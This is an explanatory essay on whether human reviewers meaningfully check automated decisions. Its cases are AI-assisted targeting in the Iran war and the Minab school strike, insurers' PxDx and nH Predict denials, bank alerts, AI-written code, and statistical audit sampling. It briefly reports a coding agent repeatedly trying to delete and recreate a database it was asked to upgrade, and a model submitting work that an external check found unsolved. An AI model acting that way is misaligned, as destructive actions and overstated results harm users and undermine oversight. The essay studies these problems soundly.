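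## Approving military targets

Unlike a wrongly stopped benefit payment, a missile strike on the wrong building can't be reversed, so a reviewer has to find the mistake before the launch. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the US military's Maven Smart System program. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 by the end of the first month. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives the same total for 38 days and puts the opening pace at more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

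A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have spent much longer on each target, because many people worked at once and had prepared some targets long before the war. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the review times.

### From sensor data to a strike

US military doctrine divides a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Analysts find something of possible military value in drone footage, satellite images or intercepted messages. They fix it by establishing what it is and exactly where it is, and they track it if it moves. In the targeting step, staff check it against a list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals, choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians the strike might kill. A commander then approves or rejects the target, usually with a lawyer's advice. After the strike, analysts assess what it hit.

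Maven, a platform built by the software company Palantir, mainly speeds up the steps before approval. Shabibi (2026) explains in *Maven's dawn* that it combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text on one screen, and that its algorithms pick out objects such as vehicles. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. In March, The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role, in which Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Pentagon officials say that people make every decision to strike.

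Detecting an object is easier to automate than working out what it means. Paul Damchik, an adviser on army intelligence, praised automatic target recognition for taking "a huge burden" off analysts, but said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). During a US raid in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The detection didn't show who was inside, but the ground commander called in an attack. It blew off one man's right arm and killed his two friends, according to Shabibi. The injured man later told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected.

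### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

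Counts of the dead differ. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 in March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) about 180 in May. In April the local prosecutor lowered Iran's official figure from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) identified 157 of the dead by name and gives a range of 157 to 168 deaths, including 123 to 125 children.

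The evidence strongly suggests that the United States was responsible. Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which no other country in the war is known to have. US officials also told reporters in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump has said that Iran was probably to blame. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said only that the incident "correlated" with a US strike.

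People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that Central Command officers worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. More recent information was easy to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images showed separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The school had a website with photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

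Some people in the military reportedly knew as well. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, published in September and based on accounts from officials familiar with the Pentagon's findings. The officials said intelligence analysts had noticed that the site had changed, but nobody put this into the main database that targeting staff used. They also blamed compressed timetables and heavy reliance on AI. According to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026), CNN's sources said the platform for preparing targets contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, which senior officials ignored for the sake of "expediency".

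Fewer people were also available to check targets. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon adopted a programme in 2022 that required planners to map where civilians were before an attack, and ended it in 2025. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, and the command is using AI instead, according to Zhang (2026) in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Planners reportedly added hundreds of sites to the lists of possible targets in the weeks before the war (Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*). If one civilian-harm check takes an hour, ten people can check 1,000 targets in two and a half weeks, while one person needs about six months.

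### How much the software was to blame

The Pentagon's unpublished review lists reliance on Palantir's system, outdated intelligence and the staff cuts among the causes, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Lawmakers say that an outside general submitted a first version of the investigation in April and that Central Command has held it since (Egypt Independent, 2026). It was still unpublished in late November, so most of the story depends on unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to blame a program or an old database rather than a commander.

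Armies made this kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The director of the CIA told Congress that the military's databases did not show the embassy's new location, and that an intelligence officer's doubts about the target had not stopped the strike. The mistake at Minab could therefore have happened without Maven, but Maven may have made it more likely, because planners who can assemble a target list much faster will probably strike more places whose records nobody has recently checked. If only 1% of 13,000 strikes relied on out-of-date records, that would be 130 strikes.

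EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven recommended the school site and the view of David Petraeus, a retired US general, that a person made the final decision. Both may be right, because a commander who sees a recommendation with exact coordinates and a military label has the formal authority to reject it but no particular reason to. Kane and Chaudhry warn that such fluent, precise recommendations may make officers too deferential. To stop the strike, the commander would have needed to see the date of the intelligence or a recent image, and to have time to look at it, but nobody has published what was on the screen.

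If CNN's sources are right, the software produced the warning that reviewers needed. Minab would then be a better example of an organisation deciding not to wait for its own checks than of supervisors being misled by software.

### The case for speed

In March, Cooper said that AI tools let commanders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The argument for speed is strongest for targets that move. If a missile launcher will fire in ten minutes, an officer who takes an hour to verify it has in effect let it fire, and people may die. Speed also helps preserve surprise, since by the second day of a war the other side will have moved whatever it can.

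People acting alone under such pressure also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* had only minutes to identify an approaching aircraft and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Better identification software might have saved those passengers.

The school at Minab, however, was a fixed site that had stood behind its own wall for about ten years. Planners had been preparing possible targets in Iran for years and could have looked at a recent image of each fixed site at any time. Unlike the C-RAM operator's half-second, the shortage of time at Minab resulted from the US government's choice of how many targets to list and when to attack.

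Finding targets faster could leave more or less time to check each one, depending on how many targets the commander wants. Suppose a team spends three hours finding and describing each target and one hour checking it, and software cuts the three hours to ten minutes. The team can now handle 3.4 times as many targets and still check each for an hour. If the commander wants ten times as many, the team has 24 minutes per target, which leaves 14 minutes for the check.

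Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that this pressure to produce numbers is the central problem. Operators have very little time to confirm that targets are legitimate, and leaders have treated the pace of strikes as if it were military success. Axios reported that Cooper told the White House in July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. A slower campaign might have gone no better, but these results make it harder to argue that the speed justified checking targets less.

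On 16 September, witnesses at a congressional hearing argued that human approval may not give people control over decisions made with AI, because AI leaves them less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics' concern extends beyond weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. This broader concern is justified, because requiring a person to approve every strike would rule out such weapons but would have changed nothing about the strike at Minab if a person did approve it.

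Reports from Gaza had raised the same problem two years earlier. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing Israeli intelligence officers, wrote that early in the war, staff spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. If their account is accurate, the check could catch a woman marked by mistake but would miss almost every man marked by mistake. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

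### What happened when Maven reached Somalia

Shabibi's study for Airwars, published in November 2026, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where the US military introduced it in December 2017. Civilian harm there rose with its introduction. The study was testing a claim that supporters of AI targeting often make, that it spares civilians by making strikes more accurate.

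The military keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used the software with strikes that didn't. They can only compare one period with another, and other things also changed between periods. The Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, and US Africa Command reported 35 airstrikes that year and 63 in 2019. At a constant risk to civilians per strike, total harm would have risen by 80% between those years even if Maven had no effect.

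Measuring harm per strike would not fully solve this, because Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes. If so, harm per strike could fall even as the software caused more deaths overall. The military has the records to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, which would give a better answer. The rise in harm therefore doesn't show that Maven caused more civilian deaths, but the evidence from Somalia doesn't support the claim that it protected civilians either.

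### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after Minab, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more public information about civilian activity near targets and have stricter procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

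Using public information is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it would have exposed the error at Minab. The school's website was independent of the military database, and a program that only checked the database against itself would have found nothing wrong. Software can also search for signs of a school at 1,000 addresses in the time an analyst needs for a few, and a false alarm only leads to a second look.

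The new flags will help only if officers act on them, and CNN's sources say officials ignored the old ones. Maven also can't correct the military's main database. An analyst who spots a school can take it off today's list, but it may reappear on a later list unless someone corrects the record. Travellers similarly faced repeated checks because border staff couldn't correct the Helios records.

The Pentagon has few people to check whether such safeguards work. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). These staff don't review individual targets, so the vacancies can't explain Minab. The work they oversee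 is also growing quickly. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon requires its units to adopt new leading models within 30 days of release. They also report that in May it went from one authorised supplier of such models to eight on its most secret networks, without a matching increase in staff to evaluate them. Because models change so often, a test of how well officers catch one model's errors may be out of date by the time the results are ready.

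Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision. The record on such checks is poor. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. More than 120 days later, it had published no findings. In May, Cooper told Congress that he and his staff had spent a weekend looking into 39 incidents described in a newspaper article and had linked only Minab to a US strike. One acknowledged match is very weak evidence of how many of the 13,000 strikes hit the wrong place, because nobody has published a full examination of even a random sample of them.

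Central Command could test its new checks by planting 50 errors in an old target list, each a building that has changed from military to civilian use, and running an exercise at wartime speed. If Maven flagged 45 of them and officers removed only 20, better software would not solve the problem, and commanders would have to allow more time or approve fewer targets.

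## Signing off insurance claims, bank alerts and software

Health insurers, banks and software companies also have people approve far more than they can read. The three industries differ in which party bears the consequences of a wrong approval, which helps explain how hard each industry looks for such mistakes.

### Cigna's batches of denials

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". At that pace, 300,000 claims took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, or about 3,000 per working day.

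PxDx uses a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for each illness. If the diagnosis on a claim doesn't match the test, the program marks the claim for refusal, and a doctor signs it in a batch with others. Former Cigna doctors said they did not see the patient's records. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Cigna had previously paid many of these claims because refusing them cost too much. A nurse and then a doctor normally reviewed each refusal, and this could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the tests themselves. The expense of a proper review had protected patients with small claims, and PxDx removed that protection. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Cigna acknowledged in an internal presentation that this would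 "create a negative customer experience", but it added the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment when a claim has the right codes, and can't deny anyone care because it runs after the treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a refusal.

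For some claims this is a reasonable defence. If a policy covers a test for five diagnoses and the claim lists a sixth, spending ten minutes comparing the codes won't change the answer. But then the program has made the decision and the doctor's signature adds nothing. A doctor who opened the file might find that the clinic had entered the wrong code, or that the patient had a good reason for the test.

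Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although nobody can document a deficiency without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

No court appears to have decided whether the doctors' signatures amounted to a review. Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. The judge dismissed their main claim because they could not point to anything in their plans that required Cigna to pay or prohibited a system like PxDx. The judge let them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to members and violated California's unfair competition law. After the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, two named plaintiffs remain.

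Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### nH Predict and the end of a hospital patient's rehabilitation

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large US insurer, concerns a program that influences decisions less directly. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the program, nH Predict, to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The program compares the patient with about six million earlier ones. Families who sued in 2023 allege that the company let these estimates replace doctors' decisions about when to stop paying.

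UnitedHealth denies this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve coverage but can't refuse it. Only its roughly 122 medical directors, who are physicians, can refuse it, and UnitedHealth says they review each patient individually without relying on nH Predict. On paper this is a better design than the Home Office's IPIC screen, because refusing coverage requires a more senior person than approving it.

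However, UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to check whether a patient still qualifies. The estimate can therefore affect how soon and how often a patient risks losing coverage, even if no doctor sees the estimate. If each check carried an independent 5% chance of refusal, a patient checked four times in a month would have a 19% chance of losing coverage, compared with 40% for a patient checked ten times.

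Staff may also have had reasons to follow the estimate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and reports that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff would have more room for judgement if the target applied only to an average over many patients.

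The lawsuit is known for the allegation that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter explains that this is the share of appealed refusals that were overturned, and the complaint says only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That is two in every 1,000, and those two probably had stronger cases than most, so we can't tell from the 90% figure how many of the other 998 should have kept their coverage.

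Potter also gives figures for all of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older people. Its insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers reversed roughly one refusal in ten. The share of refusals that were wrong could be higher, because many patients with good cases don't appeal. But some appeals succeed only because a doctor sends in a missing document, so the first reviewer may not have made a mistake.

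In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it developed nH Predict and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff involved (*Order*, 2026). The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't isolate the effect of nH Predict, because naviHealth also took over the reviews.

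The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a verdict may not settle how accurate the predictions were.

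### Laws that require a clinician to refuse

Seven US states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, and at least six others already had them, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are already in force. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on 1 January 2027, and the one in Illinois a year later. Several of these laws let software help with requests but require a qualified person to make or review a refusal, which directs reviewers' time towards the errors that hurt patients.

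The laws differ in how much that person must do. Iowa's prohibits AI as the "sole basis" for refusing a request on medical grounds and requires a qualified reviewer to make the refusal. An insurer could try to satisfy such a rule by having a doctor sign refusals in batches, since Cigna's refusals also carried a doctor's signature. Washington's law is harder to satisfy with a signature alone, because it requires a review that nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) reports that the reviewer must examine the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

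However, Washington's rule covers requests for approval before treatment, while PxDx is used to refuse payment afterwards. California's 2024 law covers reviews before and after treatment (DLA Piper, 2024) and doesn't let software refuse care on medical grounds. State laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, where UnitedHealth uses nH Predict. Since 2024, federal rules have required a clinician to review refusals by Medicare Advantage plans.

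Washington also requires insurers to report what percentage of their refusals were made with the help of AI. That would show how widely they use the software but, like an override rate, it would not show whether the reviewers caught its errors.

### Bank alerts that mostly lead nowhere

Banks have to look for signs that customers are laundering money. Their software raises an alert when transactions match a rule or receive a high risk score. One common trigger is a series of cash deposits just under $10,000, because US banks must report cash deposits above that amount. Another is money that enters an account and leaves within hours.

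An analyst then looks at the customer's job, earlier alerts and recent transactions. The analyst may close the alert after finding an innocent explanation, such as the sale of a car, or pass it to an investigator, who examines the accounts on both sides of the payments. If the activity still looks suspicious, a US bank normally has 30 days from detecting it to file a report with the authorities.

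The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 US banks for its 2018 study *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. A bank's decision to close an alert or file a report doesn't prove whether the customer committed a crime, so the false alarm rate, often given as around 95%, is uncertain. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. Most alerts don't result in a report, largely because laundering is rare among ordinary payments, as with the fraud detector described earlier.

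Banks get much better feedback on fraud alerts than on money-laundering alerts. If a payment looks stolen, the bank can hold it and text the customer, who usually knows at once whether they made the payment. If the bank lets a stolen payment through, the customer will probably complain within days. A customer who is laundering money won't complain, and the police rarely tell an analyst whether a report was useful.

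The lack of feedback makes it hard to judge software that closes money-laundering alerts by itself. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 alerts, of which 40,000 deserve a report. Its software closes 600,000 of them and is right 99.5% of the time. Analysts have 60% fewer alerts to review, but the software has closed 3,000 alerts that deserved a report, or 7.5% of the 40,000. The 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because closing every alert unread would be right 96% of the time.

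There is little public evidence on automated closure, and much of it comes from companies that sell the software. In 2023, Google Cloud said that its risk-scoring product had found two to four times as many confirmed suspicious cases at HSBC, with 60% fewer alerts. The product raised fewer alerts in the first place, which is different from closing alerts that other software has raised. The announcement also did not include a figure for real cases that the new system missed but the old one would have found.

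In 2018, US authorities imposed $613 million in penalties on U.S. Bank for a cruder way of reducing alerts. The bank had limited their number to what its staff could handle. Employees tested the cut-off by examining transactions just below it and found many that the bank should have reported, and the bank then stopped the tests.

### Code that nobody has time to read

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

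Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024, and a colleague who could review 300 lines an hour checked them in 20 minutes. At 45 times the volume, the review would take 15 hours a day. Some of the extra code is probably tests or routine material that needs less attention, and 45 times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much useful software. Even so, engineers at a company like this can't read every line. They can read the plan before the agents start, check what the tests cover, and study the few lines that control payments or access to data. They will still miss some problems they didn't think to look for.

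Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that review time was scarce before agents arrived, and that neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole of a very large codebase. Reviewers therefore depend on whatever evidence the surrounding tools record. Submitted work is by itself weak evidence that a task was solved. In one set of trials Jarmak describes, a model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks, according to an external check.

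Software engineers call a fault that gets past review and testing an *escaped defect*. Good figures on them are scarce. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise as human review declined. In 2024, however, Google's DORA research programme estimated from a survey that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of software releases. In December 2025, CodeRabbit, which sells automated review, found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-assisted changes as in human ones, but it counted problems flagged by its own tool, not escaped defects.

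The last two figures describe older models, and Claude's code may well contain fewer faults per line than people's code did in 2024. But if a company produces 45 times as much code, escaped defects per line have to fall by about 98% to keep the total from rising.

### Amazon's case against approving every action

Coding agents also run commands, and many companies have a person approve each one. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register in 2026 that this fails when people have to do it repeatedly (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Brandwine said reviewers do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", and compared them to hospital staff who jump at every alarm on their first day but stop responding after enough false ones.

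Hembree's quotations include no measurements of Amazon's own reviewers, but they fit the records in which people approved more AI-written code, with fewer comments, as they gained experience. Hembree also notes that Amazon sells the infrastructure for running agents and would benefit if customers stopped waiting for human approval. That commercial interest is a reason to want better evidence from Amazon, but it doesn't suggest that people stay alert through hundreds of approvals.

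Amazon's alternative is to give each agent narrow permissions, automatic limits and its own identity, so that the logs show which agent acted and on whose behalf. The person who deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does. Holding that person responsible doesn't undo damage such as a deleted database, so preventing harm depends mostly on the permissions and limits.

Brandwine gives the example of an agent that is asked to upgrade a database and keeps trying to delete and recreate it. Amazon got much better results by explaining to agents why an action would cause an outage than by forbidding it. Removing the agent's permission to delete the database would still be a sensible backup in case the explanation fails.

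People sometimes stop a harmful change by reading it. In 2003, somebody slipped two lines into a copy of the source code of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. The lines looked like a routine error check, but they had one equals sign where there should have been two, which would have let an attacker take full control of a computer. A developer noticed that the change had no record of approval, others read it and saw what it did, and it never reached the official version. They had only two lines to read and a reason to be suspicious, unlike an engineer skimming 4,500 lines before going home.

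### Who pays for a wrong approval

| What the reviewer wrongly approves | Who usually bears the loss | How the organisation finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a valid insurance claim | The patient | The patient appeals |
| Closing a real money-laundering alert | Victims of the crime, and the bank if regulators penalise it | An investigation, often years later |
| Releasing a fraudulent payment | The bank or the customer, depending on the law | The customer complains |
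| Merging faulty code | The company and its users | A crash within minutes, or a break-in months later |

An insurer can profit from a wrong refusal. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If it wrongly refuses $300 claims and every appeal succeeds, it pays an average of $15 per claim, plus the cost of handling the appeals. The other $285 stays with Cigna or with the employer whose health plan it runs. To make a wrong refusal cost as much as paying the claim, a regulator would have to add a penalty of $5,700 to each successful appeal. Without a penalty or similar measure, the insurer has little financial reason to pay for more careful reviews, though it may still fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

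Who bears the loss from payment fraud can change this calculation. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. On a £10,000 payment, the sending bank's share of the loss would be £5,000, so an hour of an investigator's time at £30 is worth paying for if it raises the chance of preventing a fraud by more than 0.6 percentage points. When the customer bore the whole loss, the bank had much less reason to spend that hour. The rule also gives banks a reason to delay honest payments, since customers bear most of the inconvenience.

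A bank loses little from money laundering it misses unless a regulator finds out. It can expect more trouble for failing to report a suspicious payment than for reporting an innocent one. Banks therefore have good reason to report payments when in doubt and to keep records showing that they followed the procedure, whether or not this helps catch criminals.

A software company usually bears the losses from its own crashes and can often undo a bad change within minutes. Light review makes sense for such changes, as long as somebody watches for failures after release. It makes much less sense for code that handles customers' private data, because the company can't undo a leak and the customers bear much of the harm.

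Reviewers may have different incentives from the organisation. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. If it had also shown how many of their refusals were later reversed on appeal, they would have had some reason to open a file, but so few refusals were appealed that most of their mistakes would not have been counted.

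## Auditing with samples, outcomes and machine checkers

The benefits agency with 10,000 recommendations a day can't read them all, but it can estimate quite precisely how many are wrong by using an *audit sample*, a set of cases drawn at random and examined in full. A computer should draw the cases, because staff who pick them will tend to avoid the thick files.

### What 3,000 cases can show

If auditors examine 3,000 random cases and find no errors, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 0.1%. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of finding no errors would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of cases approximates this limit, so 300 cases without an error would put it at 1%.

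Auditors will usually find some errors. To estimate a rate near $p$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, they need about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

cases. For a rate near 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is about 3,000. At the agency's 7%, about 2,500 cases give a margin of one point. The total number of decisions hardly matters. A sample of 3,000 is almost as precise for a year's 2.5 million decisions as for one day's 10,000.

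If two officials each spend ten minutes on every sampled case, 3,000 cases take 1,000 hours. Over 60 working days, that is about 17 hours a day out of the reviewers' 120.

The calculation assumes that the auditors are always right. If they notice only 60% of errors, the limit after 3,000 apparently clean cases is about 0.17%, not 0.1%. If they wrongly object to 1% of correct decisions, a machine's error rate of 0.1% will look like 1.1%. A third official should therefore settle disagreements, and none of them should see the machine's recommendation before deciding. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which proposes a way to audit labels that AI assigns to research data, similarly warns against showing auditors the salary in a job advert when they are checking whether the job is remote for a study of pay. They may be drawn to call well-paid jobs remote.

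### Rare disasters and small groups

A sample that measures the average well can miss the errors that matter most. If one decision in 10,000 wrongly ends a family's only income, the agency makes about one such mistake a day, but a random sample of 3,000 cases has a 74% chance of containing none. The agency would need to sample about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. If all these mistakes fall among the 400 high-stakes cases a day, a random sample of 1,200 of those cases would give the same chance.

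Small groups need their own samples too. If 2% of claimants use an interpreter, only about 60 of them will be in a sample of 3,000. Even if the software decides 4% of their claims wrongly, there is a 9% chance that none of the 60 shows an error.

When the agency samples some kinds of case more heavily than others, it has to weight each result by the number of cases it represents. Suppose it audits 90 of the day's 1,000 refusals and finds nine errors, and audits 90 of the 9,000 approvals and finds six. Each audited refusal represents about 11 refusals, and each audited approval represents 100 approvals. The estimate is therefore 100 wrong refusals and 600 wrong approvals, or 7% of all decisions. An unweighted average, 15 errors in 180 cases, would give 8.3% and wouldn't show that most errors are in approvals.

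*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that if a system's scores determine which cases people audit, averaging the audited cases without these weights can give a wrong result no matter how many cases they audit.

### What appeals leave out

Claimants who appeal often explain which fact the software got wrong, so appeals are useful for discovering new kinds of error, but they are a poor way to count errors. In the earlier example, 100 of the software's 1,000 refusals were wrong, and 20 of those 100 claimants appealed. If all 20 win, the agency will see successful appeals against 2% of refusals, although 10% were wrong. It can't correct this by weighting the appeals, because nobody knows each claimant's chance of appealing.

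Comparing successful appeals between groups can make the group with more wrong refusals appear to have fewer. Suppose the software refuses equal numbers of people with and without advisers, and that 100 of the refusals with an adviser and 200 of those without are wrong. If 20% of wrongly refused people with advisers appeal successfully, and 5% of those without, the agency will lose 20 appeals from the first group and ten from the second. It might conclude that the software treats people without advisers better. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret, since appeals may rise because decisions have got worse or because the agency has started printing the deadline in larger type.

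### When a refusal leaves no outcome

Some organisations, such as lenders, see outcomes only for the cases they approve. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. If a lender refuses 2,000 applicants, its records can't show how many of them would have repaid. If it lends to a random 100 of them as a test and 80 repay, it can estimate that between about 72% and 88% of the 2,000 would have repaid. If the lender loses $5,000 on each default, the 20 defaults cost it $100,000, less the interest from the other 80 loans.

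Comparing refused applicants with similar ones who got a loan is cheaper but less reliable. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the person who decided may have known something that isn't in the records. For example, a loan officer might have refused an applicant after an odd telephone call, and an analyst who has only the application form would wrongly treat that applicant as typical.

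Some decisions rule out experiments. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. A program that predicted death may look accurate because the doctors acted on the same expectation. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes scoring such programs against the outcome when it is certain, and otherwise against experts' judgement of what would have happened. This is better than leaving out the patients whose outcome is uncertain, though the experts may be wrong in the same way as the doctors.

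Benefits refusals are easier to check, because eligibility mostly depends on facts that exist when the agency decides. Auditors can reopen a random sample of refusals, ask for the missing documents and work out whether each applicant was eligible.

### Detecting drift and deciding when to stop

An error rate measured in spring may no longer hold in autumn, because the claimants, the rules or the software may have changed. Engineers call this *drift*, and audits detect it slowly. If auditors check 50 random cases a day, they will find an average of 3.5 errors a day when the error rate is 7% and five when it rises to 10%, but the daily count varies by about two by chance. Over 20 working days, they would expect to find 100 errors instead of 70, and this difference is much larger than the chance variation of about eight or nine. By then the software will have made about 6,000 extra errors.

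SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), an opinion article by a co-founder of a company that sells AI governance software, argues that sample audits do not provide real oversight of fast systems and that other AI systems should monitor them continuously. The article is right that sample audits can find problems late. Software could compare all of today's decisions with last month's and raise an alarm within hours. If the agency normally refuses 1,000 claims a day, give or take about 30 by chance, a day with 1,150 refusals is a clear sign that something has changed.

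But a change in the number of refusals doesn't show whether the decisions have become worse, because something like a factory closure could bring in a different mix of claims. Decisions can also become worse while the number of refusals stays the same. This may happen if the housing benefit rules change and nobody updates the software. The fault would show up in an audit by people who know the new rules, or in test cases that staff rewrite whenever the law changes. Continuous monitoring can shorten the delay in finding faults, but it can't replace the sample.

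The agency should decide in advance what result would make it pause the software. It could, for example, do so if auditors find 90 or more errors in a month's 1,000 cases. There is about a 1% chance of this in a given month if the true error rate is still 7%, and about an 87% chance if the rate has risen to 10%. A month is too long to wait for the gravest mistakes, so the agency could suspend all decisions of that type after a single confirmed case, until somebody finds the cause.

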